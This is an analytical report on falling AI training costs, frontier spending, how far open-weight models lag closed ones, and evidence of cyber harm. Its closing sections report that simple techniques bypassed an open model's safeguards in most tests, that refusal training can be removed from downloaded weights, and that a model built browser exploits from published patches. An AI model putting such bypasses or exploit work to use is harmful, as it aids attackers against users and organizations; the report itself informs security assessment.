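The uncertainty about hardware is much smaller than the uncertainty about software. Depending on where software gains fall within Ho's 80% interval, from 2 to 50, the project could need a well-funded company or be within reach of a graduate student. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the cost takes more than six years to fall to $1 million with yearly software gains of 1.6, about three and a half years with gains of 3, and less than two years with gains of 10.

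These costs cover only the final run, for a developer that already knows what to do. MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers discussed earlier, spent about 4.4 and 8.1 times as much on all development compute as on final runs. If the same ratios held here, total development compute for the $6.6 million run would cost $29 million to $53 million. The table is also based on the assumptions that the rate stays constant for two years, applies equally at every scale, and covers all the original model's abilities. The evidence that the rate depends on scale counts against the second assumption, and the weak general knowledge of small models counts against the third.

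### Why one cheap model is weak evidence

Calculating a rate of progress from the training costs of a new model and an older one it matches can give absurd results. DeepSeek-V3 took one eleventh as many GPU-hours as Llama 3.1 405B and came out five months later. If that were a trend, the compute needed would fall more than 300-fold a year. But much of the gap reflects Meta's choice of a dense model when mixture-of-experts designs were already available. In an even more extreme case given by Ho, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

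The shorter the time between two models, the easier it is to mistake a difference between their developers for progress over time. The choice of baseline has a similar effect, as the dispute over Grok 3 showed. Comparing a new model with an inefficient old one makes progress look rapid, and developers have an incentive to choose such a comparison.

Low-budget claims are also a biased sample. The cheapest successes attract attention, while few people report a $5,000 run that produced a mediocre model. Many of the successes rely on a teacher model or a base model, or match the older model on only a few tests. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests that benchmarks may exaggerate how fast the price of using models is falling, because distilled models do better on benchmarks than on other work. The same bias would affect estimates of how fast training compute is falling.

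A single cheap model sets an upper limit on the compute needed to reach its score, given the inputs its developer had. To estimate how fast the compute requirement falls, researchers need several such limits for the same broad capability, spread over years, from developers with comparable inputs. For most capabilities, they have fewer than ten.

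## Why frontier spending rises while training gets cheaper

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a few weeks after V3. Its app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, as NBC DFW reported, and NVIDIA's share price fell by about 17%. Many people concluded that if a cheap model could rival an expensive one, a large budget no longer bought an advantage, and the leading companies would need fewer chips.

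That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The cheap and expensive figures measure the same kind of cost.
- The cheap model matches the expensive one on everything that buyers want.
- Richer developers cannot use the same savings.
- Demand stops at the present level of capability.

The premises about costs and matching, covered in earlier sections, often fail. Future spending depends more on who can use the savings and whether buyers want better models than today's.

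### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out what happens when training becomes cheaper for everyone. They describe performance as the result of two conversions:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP, and it improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a converts FLOP into performance, and it improves with better algorithms.

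Any improvement that makes training cheaper has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The argument made after DeepSeek's release is based only on the access effect.

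Suppose one developer spends $10 million on each training run and another spends $100 million. Software progress is threefold a year and hardware progress is 1.3-fold, so each year a dollar buys 3.9 times as much training as the year before. The table shows what each developer's newest model would have cost to train with the software and hardware available at the start.

| Time | Small developer, $10 million per run | Large developer, $100 million per run | Large developer, budget growing 2.4× a year |
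|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| After 1 year | $39 million | $390 million | $940 million |
| After 2 years | $152 million | $1.5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| After 3 years | $593 million | $5.9 billion | $82 billion |

After about 20 months, the small developer can train the model that only the large one could afford at the start. By then, the large developer can train a model that would originally have cost $1 billion. If both budgets stay constant, the small developer remains 20 months behind. Faster progress shortens the delay to about 11 months if software progress is tenfold a year. The large developer's model still has ten times as much effective compute behind it.

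The last column uses the growth rate that Cottier and colleagues found for the most expensive training runs up to 2023. At that rate, the gap grows from tenfold to 58-fold in two years, even though the small developer's models improve as fast as before.

The example assumes that both developers benefit equally from new methods. DeepSeek published its methods, so its richer competitors could use the savings as well as small developers. Advances made by the leaders spread less easily. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these for GPT-4 in 2023. Some large companies also design their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

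The premise about demand is true of some tasks. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is worth almost nothing. When a task has a ceiling like this, the leader can improve very little, and cheaper training lets everyone else catch up. If all useful tasks were like this, spending on training would fall. But in other work, a small lead can be worth a great deal. Pilz and colleagues cite financial trading and lawsuits, where the reward comes from beating an opponent.

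### Amodei's argument that developers reinvest the savings

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published within days of the reaction to DeepSeek, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the fall in NVIDIA's share price "baffling". He argued that companies usually spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, and that "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".

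The essay uses illustrative numbers to show how cheaper training can lead a developer to spend more. A $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If the pattern continues, solving 80% will take a $1 billion model. A developer at 60% would have to spend another $900 million to reach 80%, which is a bad investment if the improvement brings in $600 million.

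Now suppose a new method halves the cost of every model. The 60% model costs $50 million and the 80% model costs $500 million, so moving from one to the other costs $450 million. The improvement is now worth buying, so cheaper training raises the developer's budget from $100 million to $500 million. If the improvement brought in only $300 million, the developer would stay at 60% and save $50 million. Cheaper training therefore raises spending only if the developer expects enough demand for the better model.

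Amodei also argued that V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. He estimated that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a new model of the same quality should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading US models by an amount worth another factor of two, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is $45 million, which is consistent with a few tens of millions. Outsiders can't check Sonnet's exact cost or the factor of two.

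In Amodei's argument, R1 came when reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough for large gains. Several companies with strong base models could therefore reach similar results, but he expected this to end quickly as companies increased their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Amodei has a commercial interest in these conclusions. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and needs investors to believe that larger budgets produce better models. The essay also supports stricter US export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may instead be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing more efficiently. This is compatible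 with Amodei's point about reinvestment, because a shortage of chips can lead to efficient methods, and a company with more chips can then get more out of the same methods.

### Three ways to make up for a tenfold disadvantage

In the worked example, the small developer never closes the gap because every improvement helps both developers equally. To catch up, it needs savings that help it more than they help the large one. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined three possible sources of such savings for companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power.

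A company with less computing could invent better methods, because scarcity gives it a reason to try risky ideas, while a company planning an enormous run has more to lose from a failed experiment. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention. But testing ideas also takes computing, and some inventions save more in larger runs, as the previous section described. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Ho puts the pay of junior researchers at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. This suggests that the leaders have the advantage in invention, but they also had a head start and more staff, so their record doesn't isolate the effect of computing.

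Copying the leaders' ideas can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI introduced o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. A copier still has to work out which ideas matter and then train a model, and meanwhile the leader keeps improving its own models. The leaders can copy too, especially easily when a smaller competitor publishes its methods and model.

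Training on a stronger model's outputs favors the smaller developer most clearly, because the leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI estimates that this can cut the compute needed for broad ability several times over, but probably not tenfold (see the section on language models). If the small developer in the example gained a fourfold saving this way, the gap in effective compute would shrink from tenfold to 2.5-fold, and the delay from 20 months to about 8. Leaders could limit the saving by keeping their best models to themselves or to selected customers, but they also want to sell them. OpenAI offered its September 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, to a restricted group first but planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days.

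Ho concludes that the three routes narrow a tenfold gap but do not fully close it, though Ho describes the evidence as limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that changes the result. The conclusion applies to companies that stay at a tenth of the leaders' computing, so a Chinese developer that obtained more chips would no longer have the same disadvantage. The leaders may also gain from using their best models for research before anyone else can. An OpenAI researcher said that earlier models played a major part in supervising Astra's training.

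### The case for convergence

Another argument accepts that the leaders will keep spending more, and holds that they will get less and less for it. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, model this with a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as training compute grows:

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra FLOP. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain after any amount of training, because text is partly unpredictable. By this formula, ten times as much compute reduces the rest of the loss by only 30%.

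Gundlach and colleagues compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on a model, with a leader that starts at $1,000 and increases its budget 3.57-fold each year. Both benefit equally from yearly gains of 1.4-fold in hardware and 2.8-fold in algorithms. Applying their formula gives these results:

| Years from the start | Leader's budget per model | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
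| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 |

The gap widens for 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. Both models approach the same minimum loss, and the leader gets close to it sooner. The timing is uncertain. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the gap widens for about ten years.

This argument is much stronger than the one made after DeepSeek's release, because it predicts convergence even if the leader uses every saving. Near-frontier models from companies with less computing power seem to support it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, and the two models scored similarly on several tests.

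Broader evidence from 2025 was mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best model at any price and the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed quickly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. When they instead grouped models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be constant or growing. The price result is clearer, but it is weak evidence about training costs because price measures the cost of using a model.

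Tests with a maximum score also tend to favor the convergence argument. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to MMLU-Pro scores and finds that each tenfold increase in compute adds only about one or two percentage points at the frontier. But the fitted curve levels off near 95%, and no model can score above 100%, however capable it is.

Members of the same research group took up this problem a year later. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that if a measure has an upper limit and never falls as compute grows, a leader and a follower eventually converge on it, as long as the follower's effective compute also keeps growing exponentially. Many measures without a limit behave differently. One is the length of task that a model can complete. If a model has the same small chance of error at every step, its chance of finishing a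 task falls with each step, and the longest task it can finish half the time is:

number of steps ≈ 0.69 ÷ error rate per step

The figures below are invented to show what happens when both developers improve but the leader improves faster.

| | Follower, early | Leader, early | Follower, later | Leader, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Success on a 10-step task | 90.4% | 95.1% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
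| Steps at which success falls to 50% | 69 | 138 | 693 | 3,465 |

The leader's advantage on the ten-step task shrinks from nearly five points to less than one, but its advantage in the length of task it can complete grows from twofold to fivefold. Buyers who want to hand over a month of work may therefore have more reason than before to pay for the leader's model, even though those who check a model's work every ten steps will soon have little.

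Diminishing returns still limit what the leader gains from extra compute. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the same formula, a tenfold advantage in compute lengthens the tasks a model can complete by only about 43%. These figures apply to scaling with a fixed method, and new methods such as reasoning training have produced much larger jumps. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their model may not apply to such methods, because they assume that both developers' models learn to predict the same distribution of text.

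### GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5, the flagship model OpenAI released in August 2025, seemed to contradict the idea that companies reinvest their savings. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final run took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Transformer notes that this seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

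The explanation is post-training. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then improved post-training so much that a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million and $2 million would be enough, so the final run would cost about a ninth as much.

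OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and gotten a better result than from either alone. Epoch AI believes OpenAI lacked the time, data and computing power for the necessary experiments. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially in programming, where Anthropic's models had been consistently ahead. Scaling up post-training on a smaller model was the quickest way to improve.

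OpenAI's total spending on development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Both figures rely on press reports, but even with an earlier estimate of around $8 billion for 2025, the increase was about 60%. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of the 2024 total, so even a large saving on one of them could not reduce the total much.

Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training was cheap partly because developers had only just begun to scale it, and by one estimate they could increase its compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, a $2 million post-training bill would grow to $200 million in eight months, as much as the original pre-training cost in the example. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

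OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark called the model's training the company's largest-scale run. OpenAI pre-trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data center in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026). If "largest-scale" refers to total compute, the prediction was right.

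Estimating the cost requires the type of chip and the length of the run as well as the number of chips. If 100,000 chips ran for three months, they would supply 216 million GPU-hours, somewhat fewer than the 246 million that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. At an assumed $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, pre-training would have cost about $430 million to $860 million. Newer chips do more arithmetic per hour than the H100s assumed for Grok 4, so Astra could have used more compute than Grok 4 in fewer GPU-hours. A longer run or extensive reinforcement learning could raise the cost above $1 billion.

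The larger run produced a strong model, but it does not lead in every area. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives Astra the highest score on its general capability index, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but its software engineering score of 164 was below Fable 5.1's 167.

### Demand and spending in 2026

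Large budgets appear to have kept buying an advantage after January 2025. Otherwise, the leading companies should have cut their spending, chips should have become cheaper to rent, and customers should have moved to cheaper models. Instead, OpenAI planned to triple its computing budget in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by about 30% by May. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter.

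The revenue is the best evidence of demand for models more capable than those of early 2025. Spending reflects only what companies and their investors expect, and they could be wrong. OpenAI's total spending in 2025 was more than twice its revenue. List prices are also weak evidence because they do not show how much customers buy, but OpenAI was confident enough to charge a large premium for its new model. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, five times the median for comparable models.

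The convergence argument is harder to test with a single year of data, because it is consistent with rising spending and with a lead that grows before it shrinks. It does predict smaller gaps on tests with a maximum score, but some narrowing on those tests is almost certain. Astra scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, so no later model can beat it by more than four points, and any follower that improves will get closer. So a narrowing gap on that test would not show whether the leader still had a useful advantage on longer or harder work.

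Competitors that catch up quickly can push the leaders to spend more. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* argues that open models soon match any fixed level of capability, so a company that wants to keep its market advantage has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other products. When a low-cost competitor takes away the income from last year's model, next year's model becomes more important to the leader. This may hurt profits, since each expensive advance earns a premium only until others catch up, but it is a reason to expect high spending and cheap imitation at the same time.

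The leading developers cannot increase their computing at the recent pace for much longer. OpenAI's computing grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's supply of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the operating supply at the end of that year. If their computing quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would grow from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry builds chips and data centers, on which it already spends nearly $1 trillion a year. If their training budgets stopped growing as a result, their lead over a developer with a constant budget would stop widening, as in the constant-budget column of the worked example.

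## How capable models spread beyond the leading developers

A capability can spread from a leading developer to other people in four ways. They can download a model that has it, adapt a model that nearly has it, train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or train their own from scratch. Depending on the method, training costs range from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars.

| Route | What it requires | Approximate training cost | Skill |
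|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading | A model with published weights | None | Running existing software |
| Adapting | A downloaded model and suitable examples | $7,800 for VibeThinker-1.5B, and much more for large models | Following a public recipe, or improving on one |
| Training on a stronger model's outputs | A teacher model and usually a downloaded base model | $14 for s1, or about $14,000 for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, including its data | Choosing questions and filtering answers |
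| Training independently | Chips, data and staff | $5.6 million for DeepSeek-V3's final run, or $216 million for a year of development compute at Z.ai | A large team of specialists |

Developers often combine these routes, as the s1 group did with an Alibaba model and text from Google's Gemini.

Adapting a model can improve it a great deal. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the two share a base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". By Z.ai's figures, the new model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws. That beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.2's weights were free and licensed for commercial use, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, so another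 company could have tried something similar.

Independent training takes the most experience as well as the most money. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* traces Z.ai's models to a research group at Tsinghua University that released the first GLM in March 2021. The company's engineers therefore had more than five years of practice before GLM-5.3.

### Why release decisions matter more than training budgets

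A person who downloads a model pays nothing for its training, whether the developer spent $5 million or $500 million. Cheaper training affects the spread of models through downloads only indirectly, by increasing the number of companies that can build a strong model and decide whether to publish its weights.

Suppose each company that can reach a given level of capability has a 10% chance of publishing its model. If three companies can reach that level, the chance that at least one publishes is 27%. If ten can, the chance is 65%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, but having more of them still makes a release more likely.

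A single release of a model's weights is enough for it to spread beyond its developer, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up these options for downloaded copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but people with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

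Access to a capable model can widen quickly, as it did with GLM-5.3. When Z.ai launched the model on August 14, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios. By mid-September the model was open-weight, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had assessed it as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

### Capability lag and the Epoch Capabilities Index

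The capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and another group of models reaching it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two versions. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the leader has just made an unusually large advance. Most published figures are backward-looking, because estimating the forward-looking lag requires a forecast.

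Either kind of lag needs a common measure of capability. Many recent estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which puts models on a single scale with the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described earlier. The curve for each benchmark depends on its difficulty, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point:

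predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%. A model with a capability of 158 should score 77% if the slope is 0.15, but only 60% if the slope is 0.05. A statistical program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Models can therefore be compared even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks, and a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than one on an easy benchmark.

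ECI points are meaningful only relative to other scores on the scale, where GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A model's score can change by a few points as new results arrive. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in the figures quoted in the previous section and 169 in October 2026.

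### How far behind open models are

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months, as Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from January 1 to May 28. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from random selections of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

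This rule favors open models. The average lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher outright. The 8-point gap also suggests a longer lag, because it equals about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI has also estimated that Chinese models have been about seven months behind US ones on average since 2023. Among the developers closest behind the leaders, the Chinese ones and the ones that release open-weight models are now nearly the same group, but they used to be different. Lambert points out that until about 2025 the most discussed open models were almost always Meta's Llama models. This helps explain why Epoch AI found that open models lagged by only three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025.

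How Kimi K3 compares with the leading models depends heavily on the measure. The Chinese company Moonshot announced K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. In Moonshot's published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or very long texts.

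K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis's index. scaling01 then calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for K3. That is between the scores of two OpenAI models released in February and March, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Trend lines fitted to all the leading Chinese and US models give a lag of 6.1 months.

scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would match the ECI score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organizations. That score is about 161, converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. The Chinese trend line reaches it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. The separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai both reach it in late December 2026, after less than nine months. These forecasts assume that recent trends continue, and the lines for Moonshot and Z.ai may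 be too steep because they are the fastest-improving companies in China.

### The lag in cybersecurity

For security, a model's lag in one dangerous skill matters more than its average lag across many skills. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks, where a model has to complete a long series of steps without help. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, but on the networks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. Open models released from January to September 2025 lagged by six to ten months in AISI's tests.

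Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity-only version of the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The frontier score in October was 171.

Epoch AI counted the six to seven months from those OpenAI releases to October, when it published the result. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August, when that level of capability was only about four to five months old. A backward-looking lag falls when a new open model comes out and grows until the next one, so two estimates can differ only because they were made on different days.

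The latest measurement is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, and the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed broadly the same since July, while openly available models have become more capable.

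| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the frontier, on the ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| Chinese and US models, on the ECI | Since 2023 | About 7 months |
| Kimi K3 and the US frontier, on the ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Open-weight models in AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
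| Open-weight models on the cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Is the gap closing?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap between open and closed models opens and closes in cycles. They divide the history of language models into three eras. In each era, a leading company moves ahead with an important advance, and then others work out how it was done. For each era, they scored models on typical benchmarks and measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model.

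- **Early scaling:** Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after about 17 months.
- **Reasoning:** a new version of DeepSeek's R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, after 8.5 months.
- **Agents:** Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, after 4.8 months.

They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. That pattern rests on only three cases, and the result for the last one depends on which model is chosen as the start of the era. Their own tests rated GPT-5.2 above Opus 4.5, and an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Catch-up times also differ from the lag behind the current frontier, because the leaders have usually released better models by the time an open model matches the first one of an era.

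These cycles can make a single average misleading, because a follower may be close behind at the end of an era and far behind soon after the next advance. AISI similarly warns that its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large advances in cyber capability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In February 2026, Lambert described the gap as steady at about six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months. He was surprised that it was not growing, given how much more the leading US companies spend.

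Several critics think benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which Epoch AI considers a sign that their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Practical work gives some support to this view. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart report that the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks, while open models struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scored higher on the benchmarks they chose.

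A lag measured between release dates can also miss several months of the leader's advantage, because the leader's best model may not be public. OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Release dates are still the right ones to compare when estimating how soon a capability will become widely available.

On balance, the best open models in 2026 were about four to seven months behind the best public models on broad tests, and probably further behind in practical work. The cyber results suggest that the gap has narrowed somewhat since 2025, but the general index does not.

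### What runs on one graphics card

The best open models are too large for home computers. To run a model quickly, a graphics card has to hold all its parameters in memory, and high-end gaming cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes. A parameter normally takes two bytes, so a model with 35 billion parameters needs 70 gigabytes. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 17.5 gigabytes, which fits on one card, with some loss of quality.

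Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, is the hosted version of a model of this size. Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 144.9, almost the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had in March 2025. OpenAI's o3 had raised the frontier by April 2025. A model that could run on one card in February 2026 was therefore 10 to 11 months behind the frontier, compared with four to six months for the best open models of any size.

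This estimate is rough because Qwen's score has an uncertainty interval of 141 to 151, and Epoch AI tested the hosted model, which may be better than a compressed copy. Small models also know fewer facts than an average score suggests (discussed in the section on low-budget language models).

### Free weights and expensive computers

Kimi K3 has 80 times as many parameters as that Qwen model. Even at half a byte each, its parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 17 H100 chips can hold. A user would probably need three servers with eight chips each. Renting them at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. Buying them at $40,000 per chip would cost nearly $1 million.

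These costs keep hobbyists from running the largest models privately, but they are a small obstacle for a company, a government or a well-organized criminal group. Renting the servers for ten hours would cost $480.

Most users pay much less because a hosting company can serve many customers with the same chips. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Claude models it tested. Low prices have made open models popular. In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Buyers there probably care more about price than most users do, so this ranking overstates the models' share of all use.

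A hosting company can also watch for misuse and close accounts, which is one reason a criminal might prefer a private copy. The cost of computing then limits how much that person can do with it. Someone who can afford three servers can attack only a few targets at a time, while a state with thousands of chips could run many copies at once. Export controls on chips may therefore affect how widely people can use an open model even after everyone has its weights.

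### Evidence of harm

Tests show that open models can now do serious damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI gave the open model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws being fixed and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, less than the PRX image model's 24-hour training run.

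Anthropic's researchers reached a similar view of the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress this difference. However, AISI also reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

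It is harder to show that these abilities have increased actual harm. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency explained that attackers combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell unauthorized access to models that run on someone else's servers. The agency did not say how many attacks used each source, so its report does not show how much of the rise would have happened without open models.

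The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that criminals already had. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This looks more like existing skills spreading to more people than a new kind of attack.

However, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident (Edelman, *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*). GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were both released during that period.

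The two findings are compatible. The NCSC's rise began in September, when the second poll took place. The agency also gets its reports from organizations, whose customers may not learn of a breach for months, if at all. A poll would also miss a small increase, because ordinary fraud and hacking are already common. The polls are good evidence against a large and immediate rise in attacks on individuals, but they provide little evidence about companies or the months since September.

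Open models also help people defend themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster, since a criminal group can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

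The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview so that trusted organizations could look for flaws before attackers had a similar model, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organizations found more than 10,000 in important software. But a discovered flaw is still a risk until users install the fix. At the lags measured in 2026, they have roughly four to seven months to do so.

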